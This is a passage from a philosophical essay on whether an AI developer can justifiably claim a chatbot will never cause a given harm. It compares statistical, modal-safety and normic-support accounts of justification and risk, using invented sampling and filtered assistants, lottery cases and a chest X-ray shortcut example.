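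A supporter of the statistical view can reasonably reply that the developer should lose the right to make the never claim as the sampling assistant keeps running, because the claim becomes less likely to be true. The view is harder to accept for single conversations. If the system is reliable enough, any probability threshold below 1 lets her say flatly that the harm won't occur in a given conversation. A threshold of 1 would stop her from relying on odds, but it would also stop her from saying where she parked her car, since someone could have stolen it.

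Suppose she puts the banner "This conversation will not cause the harm" on every conversation with the sampling assistant. With 20 prompts in each conversation, she posts 50 million banners a day, and each has a 0.99999998 probability of being true. Each banner meets every threshold in the table. Yet she can calculate in advance that about 365 of the banners she posts in a year will be false.

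## Must a justified claim be one that could not easily be false?

The problem with the banners may be that each could easily have been false. The assistant drew one set of random numbers and the conversation was harmless, but another set might have led to the harm. Philosophers who want more than a high probability often ask for *modal safety*. A belief is modally safe when the person who holds it could not easily have been wrong.

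Bertrand Russell's stopped clock is a standard illustration. Someone looks at a clock that shows noon, and it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a true belief and a good reason for it, but if she had looked five minutes later, she would have got the time wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains that this is why she doesn't know that it is noon.

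To say what "easily" means, philosophers use possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. A world is nearby, or close, if little would have to change to turn the actual world into it. A belief is then modally safe if

in every nearby world where the person holds the same belief on the same basis, the belief is true.

The words "on the same basis" limit which nearby worlds count against a belief. Suppose a developer believes that her filter is sound because an engineer inspected it and said so. A nearby world where the engineer finds a fault doesn't count against her, because she never forms the belief there. A nearby world counts against her if the engineer misses a fault and tells her the filter is sound, since she then holds a false belief on the same basis.

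The three main defenders of modal safety define it differently. Ernest Sosa requires that if the person were to believe the claim, it would be true. Timothy Williamson holds that someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Duncan Pritchard allows a few errors in the less close possible worlds.

All three proposed this as a condition on knowledge, so it doesn't apply directly to justification. But if people may assert only what they know, as Williamson holds, a developer may assert only claims that could not easily be false. Smith's proposal leads to a similar demand, because it requires a justified belief to be one that could be knowledge in the right conditions. If the odds behind a belief mean it could easily be false even when nothing unusual happens, it could never be knowledge, so on Smith's proposal it isn't justified.

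Justification can't require modal safety. A justified belief can be false, but a modally safe belief is always true, because the nearby worlds include the actual one. Whiting (2018) therefore defines a second kind of safety, for use with both justification and knowledge, which concerns the worlds consistent with what the person knows instead of those near the actual one.

### A few coloured balls

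Pritchard (2022), in *In defence of the modal account of legal risk*, points out that a losing lottery ticket, though unlikely to win, would have won if a few coloured balls had fallen differently. He contrasts this with his winning an Olympic gold medal in the 100 metres, which is also improbable but would take enormous changes. Someone who believes from the odds alone that her ticket has lost would believe the same thing if it had won, so her belief could easily have been false and isn't modally safe.

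If she instead reads the result in a reliable newspaper, her belief that she lost can be one that could not easily have been false, even though newspapers probably misprint results more often than any given ticket wins. If her ticket had won, the newspaper would have printed her numbers and she would have believed she had won.

The sampling assistant is like the lottery. When a conversation turns out harmless, a different random draw could have made it harmful, even with the same model, user and questions. So the developer's belief that the conversation will be harmless is unsafe if she bases it on the failure rate. This applies to every banner she posts, including the true ones.

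Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, give an example from physics that is even more like the sampling assistant. An atom of uranium-238 has a tiny chance of decaying in the next year, and because it decays spontaneously, nothing else in the world would have to be different for that to happen. They put the chance at about one in 4.5 billion, but that figure is the atom's half-life in years, and the chance is nearer one in 6.5 billion. On either figure, the decay is less probable than a harmful answer to any one query, yet on their reading of closeness the possibility of decay is still extremely close.

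### How easily could the filter have been faulty?

Suppose the filtered assistant's filter is sound, so the claim that the assistant will never cause the harm is true. Whether the developer's belief in this claim is modally safe depends on how the filter came to be sound and can't be determined from the figure of 1 in 1,000.

Suppose a script picked the filter at random from 1,000 stored copies, one of which was corrupt. The script could easily have picked the corrupt copy, so the developer's belief that the filter works is modally unsafe if she bases it on the odds, just like the belief that a lottery ticket will lose. Now suppose several working checks would have stopped any faulty copy, and the 1 in 1,000 chance reflects only her doubts about those checks. A lot would have had to go wrong for a faulty filter to ship, so her belief is modally safe. She may have the same evidence in both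 cases and be unable to tell which she is in.

An inspection helps even if the script did pick at random, as long as the engineer would have noticed the corrupt copy. The inspection then plays the same role as the reliable newspaper. The filter could still easily have been faulty, but if it had been, the developer would not have believed it was sound.

Possible worlds with a different past have to count too, so it wouldn't help her to object that the filter has already shipped and no future event can make it the corrupt copy. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, point out that if nearby worlds had to share the actual past, a belief about the past would normally be safe just because it was true, even if it was a lucky guess about last week's lottery.

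### Shortcuts in a chest X-ray model

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, uses modal safety to explain why people should distrust some models that get most answers right. In his main example, taken from work by DeGrave and colleagues, a hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The images of patients with Covid come from one collection and those of patients without it from another. The collections differ in how much space appears above the patients' shoulders. The model learns to use this difference and does very well in tests.

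The space above the shoulders is a shortcut, a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the data but not causally connected to it. Suppose the model correctly diagnoses a patient with Covid partly from her position. In a nearby world she stands in the same place but is healthy, and the model may still report Covid. A doctor who trusted the diagnosis would then have a true belief that could easily have been false. DeGrave and colleagues tested for this by combining images of healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, and the model did worse on them.

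But a model can use an irrelevant feature and still support modally safe beliefs. In one of Vandenburgh's examples, x and y are each 0 or 1, and a model has to predict x. It calculates x + 0.3xy and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The model is always right because y can change the result but never the output. An engineer who finds that a filter uses a seemingly irrelevant feature has a reason to investigate, but hasn't yet shown that the filter could easily fail.

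Beliefs can also become unsafe while the model stays the same. Vandenburgh imagines a detector that can tell Covid patients from healthy people but misclassifies SARS, a related disease, as Covid. It works well where SARS is rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because a patient it correctly diagnoses could easily have had SARS instead. A chatbot developer has the same problem if her filter doesn't work in a language that becomes common among her users.

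Vandenburgh thinks that a model has to withstand the tricks that are likely where it operates, not every possible trick. Similarly, people can know by sight that an animal is a zebra, although somebody could in theory disguise a mule. This doesn't much help the developer of a public chatbot, since some users are already trying to get the harmful answer. Vandenburgh accepts that stronger protection may be necessary where developers can't control the inputs and attackers are sophisticated.

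His question also differs from the developer's. He asks whether a user knows that an output is correct, so he keeps the output the same and imagines different facts. The developer wants to know that no output in a whole deployment will be harmful, so she must also consider different outputs. A user who asks the sampling assistant for a pancake recipe can read the answer and know that it contains no instructions for chlorine gas, because she would have seen them. The developer couldn't check this way because she made her claim before anyone could read the answer.

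### How small a chance can a developer ignore?

A model that samples from its full output distribution has some chance of writing any given text. If every outcome with a positive chance counted as one that could easily happen, any claim about what such a model will write could easily be false, however harmless the question.

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio show that this problem extends far beyond computers. On a natural reading of quantum mechanics, a dropped marble has a tiny chance of tunnelling through the house and landing intact on the ground underneath. If that possibility were close, nobody would know that a dropped marble would land on the floor, and people would know almost nothing about the future. To avoid this result, Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio argue, a defender of modal safety must deny that every outcome with a positive chance is close.

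The developer of the sampling assistant can then ask why the assistant's failures are like winning tickets and not like tunnelling marbles, since all of these depend on a random event turning out differently. The most obvious difference is that tunnelling is vastly less probable, but a defender who relies on that is again using the statistical view's threshold.

She could instead count how many random events would have to change. A harmful text made of a hundred unlikely tokens needs a hundred unusual draws, while one unusual opening word might be enough to turn a refusal into a harmful answer. This measure of distance differs from probability, but it gives strange results. One draw with a one-in-a-trillion chance would count as closer than three draws with a one-in-a-hundred chance each, although the three together are a million times more likely.

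The versions of modal safety differ in how much error they allow. For Williamson and Sosa, a belief is unsafe if the person is wrong in even one nearby world. Pritchard requires the belief to be true in *most* nearby worlds and in *all* the very close ones. He bases this on the idea that luck comes in degrees. A person is luckier to survive a sniper's shot that misses by a centimetre than one that misses by a metre.

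Requiring only that a claim be true in most nearby worlds is nearly the same as the statistical view. Suppose the worlds near a conversation with the sampling assistant differ only in their random draws, and each possible draw is weighted by its probability. In a conversation of 20 prompts, the harm then occurs in 20 out of every billion worlds. The table compares the versions. In it, "most" means at least 99.99%, which is also the threshold for the statistical view.

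| Claim that the harm won't occur | True in all nearby worlds? | True in most nearby worlds? | Probable enough on the developer's evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling assistant, one conversation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sampling assistant, one day | No | No | No |
| Filtered assistant, no time limit, script picked the filter at random | No | No | No |
| Filtered assistant, no time limit, working checks would have stopped a fault | Yes | Yes | No |

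For the sampling assistant, "most nearby worlds" and "probable enough" always give the same answer. They differ for the filtered assistant in the last row because modal safety depends on facts about the checks that the developer's evidence doesn't include. So the weaker version is equivalent to the statistical view when the only thing that could vary is a random draw whose odds the developer knows, but not when there may be a hidden defect.

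Pritchard can avoid the collapse because he also requires truth in all very close worlds. A different random draw is about as small a change as possible, so even the claim about one conversation fails his test. But this solution depends on counting such draws as very close, and the marble example shows how hard it is to do that consistently.

Vandenburgh finds it plausible that nearby worlds include any possibility whose probability is above a certain threshold. That works well for the SARS patients, but in a large enough lottery each ticket's chance of winning falls below the threshold, so the belief that the ticket has lost counts as modally safe after all. The result also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. If the threshold is one in a million, the failure of any particular query today is too improbable to count, but the possibility that some query fails today has a 63%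 chance and does count. Vandenburgh would need a rule for choosing between these descriptions.

Philosophers disagree about whether closeness adds anything to probability. Yang argues that modal accounts of luck reduce to probability and that lotteries are not a counterexample. In *Probability and Danger* (2009), Williamson maintains that safety is "modal, not probabilistic, in structure".

Hirvelä and Paterson combine the two. They weight each possible world by its similarity to the actual world, with the weights adding up to 1. The risk of an outcome is the total weight of the worlds where it happens. This works for Pritchard's examples, but for the sampling assistant it gives the same result as the statistical view. If all the possible draws leave the world about equally similar to the actual one, the risk that a query gets a harmful answer is again about one in a billion.

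### Risk as closeness

Pritchard also uses closeness to define risk. On his modal account, an outcome is riskier the closer the nearest possible world in which it happens, whatever its probability. He supports this with two imaginary bombs. One will explode if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery. The other will explode only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a complete sentence of Polish in her next speech. Pritchard stipulates that each bomb has a one in 14 million chance of exploding, but he judges the lottery bomb far riskier because it could easily go off.

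Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, put these cases to 105 people. Most judged the two bombs equally risky, although they tended to prefer facing the second. Ebert and colleagues also doubt that the odds are equal. A bookmaker quoted them 5,000 to 1 for a ten-goal win like the one in the example. If all three events had about those odds and were independent, the chance of the second bomb exploding would be about one in 125 billion. A reader who finds the second bomb less risky may not believe the stated probability.

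The modal account also has trouble with another pair of bombs. O'Sullivan and Mace (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, discuss a case from Ebert and colleagues in which both bombs depend on a lottery, but the chance of an explosion is one in 14 million for one bomb and one in a billion for the other. The first bomb seems riskier, but the modal account can't explain why, because either bomb would explode if only a few balls fell differently. For the same reason, the account would not count it as a reduction in risk if the developer cut the sampling assistant's failure rate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, even though this would prevent almost all of the harmful answers. A measure of risk that ignores such an improvement is a poor guide to protecting people.

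Ebert and colleagues' main objection is that, on the modal account, whatever actually happens was at maximal risk of happening, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. They imagine someone who is about to drill into a wall in a house built in the 1970s and wonders whether the wall contains asbestos. On the modal account, the risk of asbestos is maximal if it does and lower if it doesn't. She therefore can't judge that the risk is low without also judging that the wall contains no asbestos, which is what she doesn't know.

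Pritchard replied that this confuses the actual risk with a reasonable assessment of it. The actual risk depends on all the facts, but people must assess it from limited information, and a reasonable assessment can turn out to be wrong. The driller can judge how close the danger is from what she knows about the wall, without first settling whether it contains asbestos.

Smith answered in *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023) that the objection still stands. As O'Sullivan and Mace explain his argument, a low modal risk of asbestos *entails* that there is no asbestos, so nobody is in a position to judge that the risk is low unless they are in a position to judge that the wall is free of asbestos. They add an example of two neighbours who have identical evidence about their walls, only one of which contains asbestos. On the modal account, the neighbour with asbestos runs a greater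 risk, although both ought to take the same precautions.

One possible solution is to measure closeness from the world as the evidence presents it, rather than from the actual world. Pritchard suggests modelling reasonable assessments of risk this way. O'Sullivan and Mace reply that defining risk itself this way would produce a very different theory from his, because he wants risk to be an objective feature of the world.

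Smith seems to be right about what the modal account implies, which is awkward for developers. In ordinary speech, "there is a low risk that the assistant will cause this harm" is a cautious alternative to "it never will". On the modal account, the "low risk" claim is stronger, because it means that the harm doesn't occur in the actual world or in any other close world. So a developer who couldn't justify saying "never" couldn't justify saying "low risk" either.

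This is a problem for the modal account as a theory of risk, but much less of a problem for modal safety as a condition on knowledge, because nobody can know something false anyway. Still, it means that a developer can't simply check whether her claim is modally safe before she makes it; she can have at most evidence that a failure would be remote.

### How could a developer tell which failures are close?

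Nobody has a precise test for whether a claim could easily have been false. Williamson thinks whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether people would say the person has knowledge, so he doesn't offer modal safety as a way of deciding hard cases. 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology* reports Hawthorne's complaint that philosophers who accept modal safety mean different things by "close". Some mean danger, and others mean similarity, chance or what would normally happen.

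A mathematical measure of similarity between images can't determine which cases could easily have occurred. Vandenburgh notes that moving a patient a few centimetres can change many pixels in her X-ray, although she could easily have stood there. And if a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's, the two images would be identical, but the world would have to change a lot for that to happen.

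The same is true of prompts. A user could easily have asked a question in completely different words, so a failure that appears only after rewording can still be a close possibility. For example, Phi-4 became far more likely to give a harmful answer to one question after an ordinary rewording, and a developer who tested only the original wording would have missed this.

Pritchard advises the operator of a nuclear power station to add a second safety system that starts if the first one fails, because an unlikely failure may still be close, meaning that little would have to be different for it to happen. The operator should also investigate hazards, such as extreme weather and earthquakes, that could bring a disaster closer than it seems. For an AI developer, the value of a backup depends on how it works. If the filter and its backup are both language models that sample their verdicts, the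 harm may require only different random draws in each. The backup then makes the failure less probable without clearly making it more remote. If the backup instead always blocks a fixed list of chemical names, those names can get through only if someone changes the list or switches it off.

The developer can also start from the failure and look for the smallest change that would have led to it. If one engineer could have shipped a faulty filter by mistyping a line in a settings file, the failure could easily have happened, even if nobody had ever made that mistake. It would have been less easy if the typo also had to get past an automatic test and a second engineer. How much less is a matter of judgement and depends on details that a description of the process may omit, such as whether the second engineer actually reads what she approves.

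## Is it enough that a failure would be rare, or must it be abnormal?

An engineer who traces a harmful answer to a mistyped line in a settings file has explained why it happened. If the sampling assistant gives a harmful answer, she may find only an unlucky random draw. Martin Smith bases a theory of justification on this difference. In his theory, justification depends on whether an error would need explaining, not on how probable the error is or how easily it could happen.

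Smith's main example in *Justification, Normalcy and Evidential Probability* involves two laptops. Someone sets up her laptop so that a random number determines the background colour whenever it starts. One number in a million makes it red, and all the others make it blue. She turns it on in a library but, before the screen lights up, walks over to a friend and sees that his laptop has a blue background. Smith points out that her own background has a 99.9999% chance of being blue. The chance that her friend's is blue is probably a little lower, since people sometimes hallucinate or misjudge colours in odd lighting. Yet she may say flatly that her friend's background is blue, while she should say only that her own is almost certainly blue. If her battery died before she got back, she might think she would never know what colour it had been.

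Smith explains this by asking what an error would involve. If her friend's screen looks blue but isn't, something must have gone wrong with the lighting or with her eyes. But her own screen could be red without anything having gone wrong, because the generator would simply have produced one of its million numbers, and that number needs no more explanation than any other.

Smith, in *What Else Justification Could Be*, calls the missing ingredient normic support. Evidence E normically supports a claim P when, given E, it would take more explanation for P to be false than for P to be true. He also defines it with possible worlds, which he ranks by how normal they are. E normically supports P when

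P is true in all the most normal worlds where E is true.

Let E be the fact that the friend's screen looks blue to her. In the most normal worlds where E is true, her eyes and the lighting work properly, and the screen is blue. Worlds where the screen looks blue but is red are less normal, because they all contain some malfunction. Now let E be the fact that a random number chose her own screen's background, with a one-in-a-million chance of red. The screen is red in some of the most normal worlds where this is true. It doesn't matter how few of these worlds have a red screen, because P has to be true in all of the most normal worlds where E is true.

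Smith first proposed only that a belief must have normic support to be justified. *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness* also treats such support as sufficient.

### Normal does not mean usual

People often use "normal" to mean frequent, as when they say that it's normal to be right-handed. In Smith's sense, if Tim would normally be home by six, there must be some explanation when he isn't, such as a late meeting or a broken-down car. This can be true even if Tim is usually late. When roadworks have delayed him every day for months, his neighbour can still say that he would normally be home by six if it weren't for them.

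Normic support can also apply to predictions, and the claim that a system will never cause a given harm is a prediction. In an example that Smith borrows, a golfer on a calm day hits a six-foot putt well and watches the ball roll straight towards the hole. If it doesn't drop, a gust of wind or something on the green must have interfered, so she is justified in believing that it will drop.

A lottery win needs no such interference. Smith imagines that Bob has one of 100 tickets in a local lottery and one of a million in a national lottery, and has lost both. He watched the local draw on television and heard the announcer read out someone else's number, but he hasn't seen the national result. Bob may say that he has lost the local lottery, but he should say only that he has almost certainly lost the national one.

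This isn't because he has better odds of being right about the local lottery. If the announcer gets the winning number wrong once in 10,000 draws, the chance that Bob really won is about

1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000,

the same as his chance of having won the national lottery. Smith thinks that such mistakes are probably more common than that, so Bob is more likely to be wrong about the local draw. But if he is wrong about it, somebody misread a ticket. If he is wrong about the national draw, there is nothing to explain, because some ticket had to win.

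Smith adds that Bob would be just as justified if the announcer had misread the ticket and Bob had won. A false belief can have normic support because that support depends on which worlds are most normal given a person's evidence, and the actual world may not be one of them. This is a major difference from modal safety, which only true beliefs can have.

### The two assistants

The sampling assistant works like the laptop with the random background. Each answer is a random draw, and the one draw in a billion that produces the harm needs no more explanation than the others. The developer's evidence about the failure rate therefore gives no normic support to the claim that a conversation will be harmless, or even that a single answer will be. Cutting the rate to one in a trillion would make these claims more probable but would still give them no normic support. She may say that harm is extremely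 unlikely, but she can't justify any of the stronger claims on her banners.

The filtered assistant can cause the harm only if its filter is faulty, so the verdict depends on whether a faulty filter would be abnormal. The 1 in 1,000 figure doesn't show whether it would be.

In the first case, the script picks one of 1,000 copies at random, and the developer knows that exactly one is corrupt. Smith describes a similar case in *Between Probability and Certainty*. A hundred people, including Joe, attend a concert for which only one ticket was sold, so it's 99% likely that Joe is a gatecrasher. But if he turns out to have bought the ticket, nothing abnormal has happened, because someone there had to have bought it. Similarly, if the script picks the corrupt copy, that pick needs no explanation, though the corruption itself may.

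Now suppose that the developer doesn't know of any corrupt copy. She knows how the filter works, and the 1 in 1,000 figure comes from past filters, in which every fault was due to somebody's mistake. She is then more like someone whose friend seems healthy. We know from statistics that a few apparently healthy people will soon have a fatal heart attack. But Smith says that such a death would need a special explanation, whereas continued health would not, so he thinks people can be justified in believing that a friend who seems healthy won't soon die this way. By the same reasoning, this developer can be justified in believing that her filter is sound, although it is no more likely to be sound than the randomly chosen copy.

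Having an engineer inspect the random copy would help here, as it does with modal safety. In *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof*, Smith describes three ways to explain false testimony: the speaker was insincere, something impaired her judgement or her view, or she didn't have enough evidence. If the engineer took the filter apart and reported that it was sound, her report gives normic support, because something must have gone wrong if it is false. But the support disappears if the developer learns that she only ran three million tests, because a faulty filter could pass those by luck without anything abnormal happening.

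The table compares the three views on the claim that one conversation of 20 prompts will be harmless. The statistical view here requires a probability of at least 99.99%.

| Assistant and evidence | Statistical view | Modal safety | Normic support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling assistant, known failure rate | Yes | No | No |
| Filtered assistant, copy picked at random, developer knows only the odds | Yes | No | No |
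| Filtered assistant, checks would have stopped a faulty copy, developer knows only the odds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Filtered assistant, careful engineer took the filter apart and found it sound | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filtered assistant, engineer took the filter apart and missed a fault | Yes | No | Yes |

A claim can have modal safety without normic support, or the reverse, when the developer's evidence doesn't match the facts. This happens either because good checks protect the filter without her knowing or because an engineer misses a fault. Since a developer has only her evidence to go on when she makes a claim, normic support is easier for her to check.

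### Is a harmful answer a malfunction?

Real chatbots are harder to classify than these two assistants. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and it nearly always does. When it gives a harmful answer, that could be a defect with an identifiable cause, or just one of the outcomes that its sampling allows.

Engineers who investigate failures often find causes, such as the fraction 2/7 in Kim and colleagues' maths problem or the rewording that made Phi-4 far more likely to give a harmful answer. If someone has spent a week designing a prompt to defeat the safeguards, that also explains the failure, much as a hidden red light explains why a white wall looks red.

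On Smith's account, an assistant could *normally* refuse even if attackers got through every day, just as roadworks can delay Tim every day without making it normal for him to be late. But someone who knows that the roadworks are still there isn't justified in announcing that Tim will be home by six, because she already has the explanation for his being late. Likewise, a developer who knows that working attacks are circulating isn't justified in claiming that the assistant will always refuse.

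The case for treating harmful answers as ordinary outcomes starts with repeating the same request many times, as Angell and colleagues did. If a model refuses thousands of times and then complies, the request and the model are the same and only the random draws have changed. There may be no better explanation for the harmful answer than how those draws came out. The seed of the random-number generator does explain it, but it explains each refusal equally well, so the harmful answer needs no more explanation than a refusal does.

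The developer can't avoid this problem by pointing out that she trained the model to refuse. The laptop's owner may have set the odds to favor blue because she likes it, but a red background would still need no special explanation.

Both sides have a point, because they are explaining different things. An engineer can ask why this run was harmful when the last one wasn't, and the answer may be luck. She can also ask why the model has any appreciable chance of answering this request harmfully, and the answer may be that the safety training didn't cover that wording. So the same harmful answer can be both a random outcome among thousands of runs and a sign of a defect in the trained model.

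Smith's definition helps to decide which description matters because it keeps the evidence fixed. If the developer's evidence already includes a known failure rate, one more harmful answer needs no further explanation, so she has no normic support for the claim that a conversation will be harmless. She might still have normic support for other claims, such as the claim that the training covered a certain kind of request, because if that were false, somebody must have left something out.

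This gives an awkward result when two developers have identical models but different evidence. One has seen only refusals and assumes that a harmful answer would mean something had broken. The other has measured a failure rate of one in a billion. The second developer knows more, and what she has learned is reassuring, but she seems to lose the right to make a flat claim. In *Normalcy, justification, and the easy-defeat problem*, Backes objects more generally that, on views like Smith's, seemingly insignificant evidence can have considerable power to defeat a justified belief.

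Smith could reply that the first developer never had the right to make the claim. Anyone who knows that a model samples from its full distribution knows that it could produce harmful text, even without measuring how often it does, so a developer gains no advantage by not measuring. But the model could also produce nonsense, so by the same reasoning the developer couldn't say outright that it will answer a question about pancakes in English.

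Smith accepts consequences of this kind. The chance that 100 fair coins all land heads is about one in 10³⁰. He thinks someone about to flip them still isn't justified in believing that this won't happen, because that sequence needs no more explanation than any other. He acknowledges a worry that the same reasoning could undermine beliefs based on thermometers and weighing scales, whose readings contain random noise. He tentatively concludes that this position still has the best balance of advantages and disadvantages.

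A developer would then have to hedge almost everything she said about a model that samples its outputs, and readers couldn't tell from the hedges which failures were worth worrying about.

### Grouping the answers differently

Goodman and Salow, whose theory Smith discusses, avoid this result by letting normality depend on how people group the outcomes. An outcome is more normal if it belongs to a more probable group. For the 100 coins, someone who groups the sequences by number of heads finds that more than 90% of the sequences have between 42 and 58 heads. With a threshold of 90%, she may believe the number of heads will be in that range. If she instead treats every sequence as its own group, all the groups are equally probable and she can't rule any of them out.

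A developer could use this theory to justify a claim about one conversation if she grouped the model's answers as "harmful" and "harmless". For the sampling assistant, the harmful group would have a probability of only 20 in a billion. But if she treated each exact wording as its own group, a particular harmful text might be no less probable than a particular pancake recipe, and she might then be unable to rule it out.

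Smith objects that a new way of describing the outcomes shouldn't change what anyone may believe about them. Suppose each coin has a yellow dot on one side, sometimes on heads and sometimes on tails. The dots have no effect on how the coins land. But if someone starts counting both heads and dots, under Goodman and Salow's theory she can no longer say that there will be between 42 and 58 heads. If half the dots are on heads, she has to widen the range to between 40 and 60. The same objection seems to apply when a developer sorts answers into "harmful" and "harmless", since she learns nothing new about what the model will write by choosing these categories.

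### When a failure is probably abnormal

Many real failures probably involve both a fault and bad luck. Smith describes a weaker relation, approximate normic support, that may suit these cases. Evidence gives a claim this kind of support when it is highly probable, though not certain, that there would be a special explanation if the claim were false. His example is a suspect identified only through a search of a DNA database. If the suspect is innocent, the match could be pure chance, but a laboratory error or a contaminated sample is far more likely.

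Suppose even a sound filter lets through one harmful answer in a trillion at random. In a conversation of 20 prompts, the chance of harm from a faulty filter is 20 in a billion, and the chance from a random leak is about 20 in a trillion. If the conversation did produce the harm, the probability that the filter was faulty would be about 99.9%. The developer therefore has approximate normic support for claiming that the conversation will be harmless.

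This support doesn't hold over a year of traffic. The leak alone has a 31% chance of causing at least one failure in that time, compared with 0.1% for a faulty filter. If a failure occurred during the year, the chance that the filter was faulty would be only about 0.3%. Smith keeps to the stricter version of normic support and discusses the weaker one only as an option.

### Is normality too obscure?

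Smith admits he lacks a full account of what makes one situation more normal than another. He defends the idea by comparing it with the distinction between statistical generalizations and laws that hold when nothing interferes, which many philosophers of science already accept. People can't explain everything at once, so they treat some conditions as the default and explain departures from them.

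That is a good reason to take the idea seriously, but it doesn't settle disputed cases. When Smith discusses heart attacks, he relies partly on how people are inclined to think about them. He also grants that a pessimist might see her future health as a matter of pure chance. Two engineers could disagree about software faults in the same way, and no measurement would show which was right. A regulator would find it hard to enforce a standard that depended on settling that disagreement.

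Another worry is that normic support can excuse a developer who ignores good statistics. Suppose one filter in five ships with a fault, always because somebody made a mistake. Each fault still needs an explanation, so the developer may have normic support for the claim that her filter is sound, even though it has a 20% chance of being faulty. Smith takes seriously the view that people are sometimes justified in believing things that are very unlikely given their evidence. But he also describes a "hybrid" view, on which a justified belief needs both normic support and a high probability. He finds this view less elegant but attractive in many ways.

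For public safety claims, the hybrid view is clearly better. With a probability threshold of 99%, it rules out the claim about the filter when the chance of a fault is 1 in 5, but allows it when the chance is 1 in 1,000 and any fault would be abnormal. It still rules out unqualified claims about the sampling assistant.

### Would it be better for mistakes to be unlikely?

Smith says that if a belief with normic support turns out to be false, some interfering factor must explain why, so the mistake is excusable. Chappell, in *Justification and Explanatory Normalcy* (2013), replies that when the stakes are high, he would rather his mistakes were unlikely than excusable. He thinks people make better decisions when they follow the probabilities.

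Chappell's objection concerns cases like Smith's example of a bus that damages a car. In one version, a witness says that the bus belonged to the Blue-Bus company. In the other, there is no witness, but 95% of the buses in the area that day belonged to Blue-Bus. Smith thinks that the witness's word can justify believing that it was a Blue-Bus bus and that the 95% figure can't, and courts tend to treat such evidence the same way. But if relying on witnesses gives the right answer 90% of the time, it would lead to 100 mistakes in 1,000 such cases, while relying on the statistics would lead to 50. Chappell concludes that courts should give more weight to statistics and less to eyewitnesses.

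A developer could face the same choice. Suppose an engineer has examined one filter closely and reported that it is sound, and one such report in 1,000 is wrong. A script has picked another filter at random from a million copies, exactly one of which is corrupt. On Smith's theory, the developer may say without qualification that the inspected filter is sound, but not that the randomly chosen one is, even though the inspected filter is 1,000 times more likely to be faulty. If the filters are otherwise alike and she can install only one, she should install the randomly chosen one.

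Smith grants a critic like Chappell that the preference for witnesses over statistics may be a prejudice, and offers his theory as a way to make sense of the preference if it isn't. He distinguishes two kinds of protection against error: a high probability makes all errors rare, while normic support rules out errors that have no special explanation. He thinks a person can reasonably want either. He also separates believing a claim from judging it probable. The developer can judge that the randomly chosen filter is almost certainly sound, and install it for that reason, without believing outright that it is sound.

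This last reply works for the two filters, but Smith also connects justified belief with action. He says that Bob may reasonably throw away his local lottery ticket but not his national one. If the two prizes were equal, and announcers misread more than one number in 10,000, Bob would be throwing away the ticket that was worth more on average. Chappell seems right that probabilities should guide choices like these.

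Chappell also doubts that flat beliefs matter much, since a person can make decisions using only her degrees of confidence. But a developer who says "never" to the public is making a flat claim, and her listeners, like Bruce waiting for his lottery result, will assume that she has grounds beyond the odds. She has such grounds for the inspected filter, because something would have to go wrong before the harm could occur, but not for the sampling assistant, which could give a harmful answer while working exactly as she built it.

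## Do justified claims about single interactions add up to a justified “never”?

A developer who is justified in believing that each single interaction will be harmless might conclude that the system will never cause harm. That conclusion is justified if conjunction closure holds, which is the principle that anyone justified in believing each of several claims is also justified in believing them all together.

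Closure is hard to deny when there are only a few claims. Smith, in *The Hardest Paradox for Closure*, imagines someone who writes "true" under each of several claims in a truth table and then hesitates over the column for their conjunction. An onlooker would think she didn't know how to fill in the table, not that she doubted the conjunction. If closure fails, people should sometimes believe each claim in a series without believing that all of them are true, and Smith finds it unclear how anyone would do that.

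The statistical view has to give up closure. If the threshold is 0.99, two independent claims with a probability of 0.99 each meet the threshold, but their conjunction, with a probability of 0.9801, does not. The same happens at any threshold t between 0 and 1, because t × t is less than t. How fast the probability falls as claims are added depends on how much their possible errors overlap. If each of n claims has a probability ε of being false, the probability that all of them are true is at least 1 − nε and at most 1 − ε, which it reaches when the claims are all false in the same cases.

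On the normic view, closure always holds. Suppose evidence E normically supports each of P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ, meaning that each is true in all the most normal worlds where E is true. Then their conjunction is also true in all those worlds, so E normically supports the conjunction too.

This proof does not depend on the size of n. Smith also derives a stronger result, which he calls the Minimum Conjunct Rule: a conjunction has exactly as much support as its weakest member. A developer who extends her claim to another well-inspected filter therefore does not weaken its support, whereas on the statistical view each additional independent claim makes the conjunction less probable.

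Modal safety carries over from individual beliefs to their conjunction only if a safe belief must not be held falsely in any nearby world, and if the same worlds count as nearby for every belief. The developer must also infer the conjunction from the individual beliefs, so that wherever she believes it, she believes each of them on the same basis. Any nearby world where she was wrong about the conjunction would then be one where she was wrong about one of its parts, and there are no such worlds if each part is safe. A weaker version of safety, which requires truth only in *most* nearby worlds, may not carry over. Suppose there are 101 nearby worlds and each of 100 claims is false in a different one. Each claim is true in 100 worlds, but all the claims are true together in only one.

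### A million installations

A third invented example shows what closure can lead to. A developer sells an assistant that runs on customers' own machines. It has a million installations, each with its own filter, and an engineer has inspected every filter and found it sound. A filter will eventually let the harm through if and only if it is faulty. If a filter is faulty despite the inspection, somebody must have made a mistake. Based on past records, the chance of this is 1 in 100,000 for each filter, independently of the others.

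The developer should expect about ten faulty filters. The probability that there are none is

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

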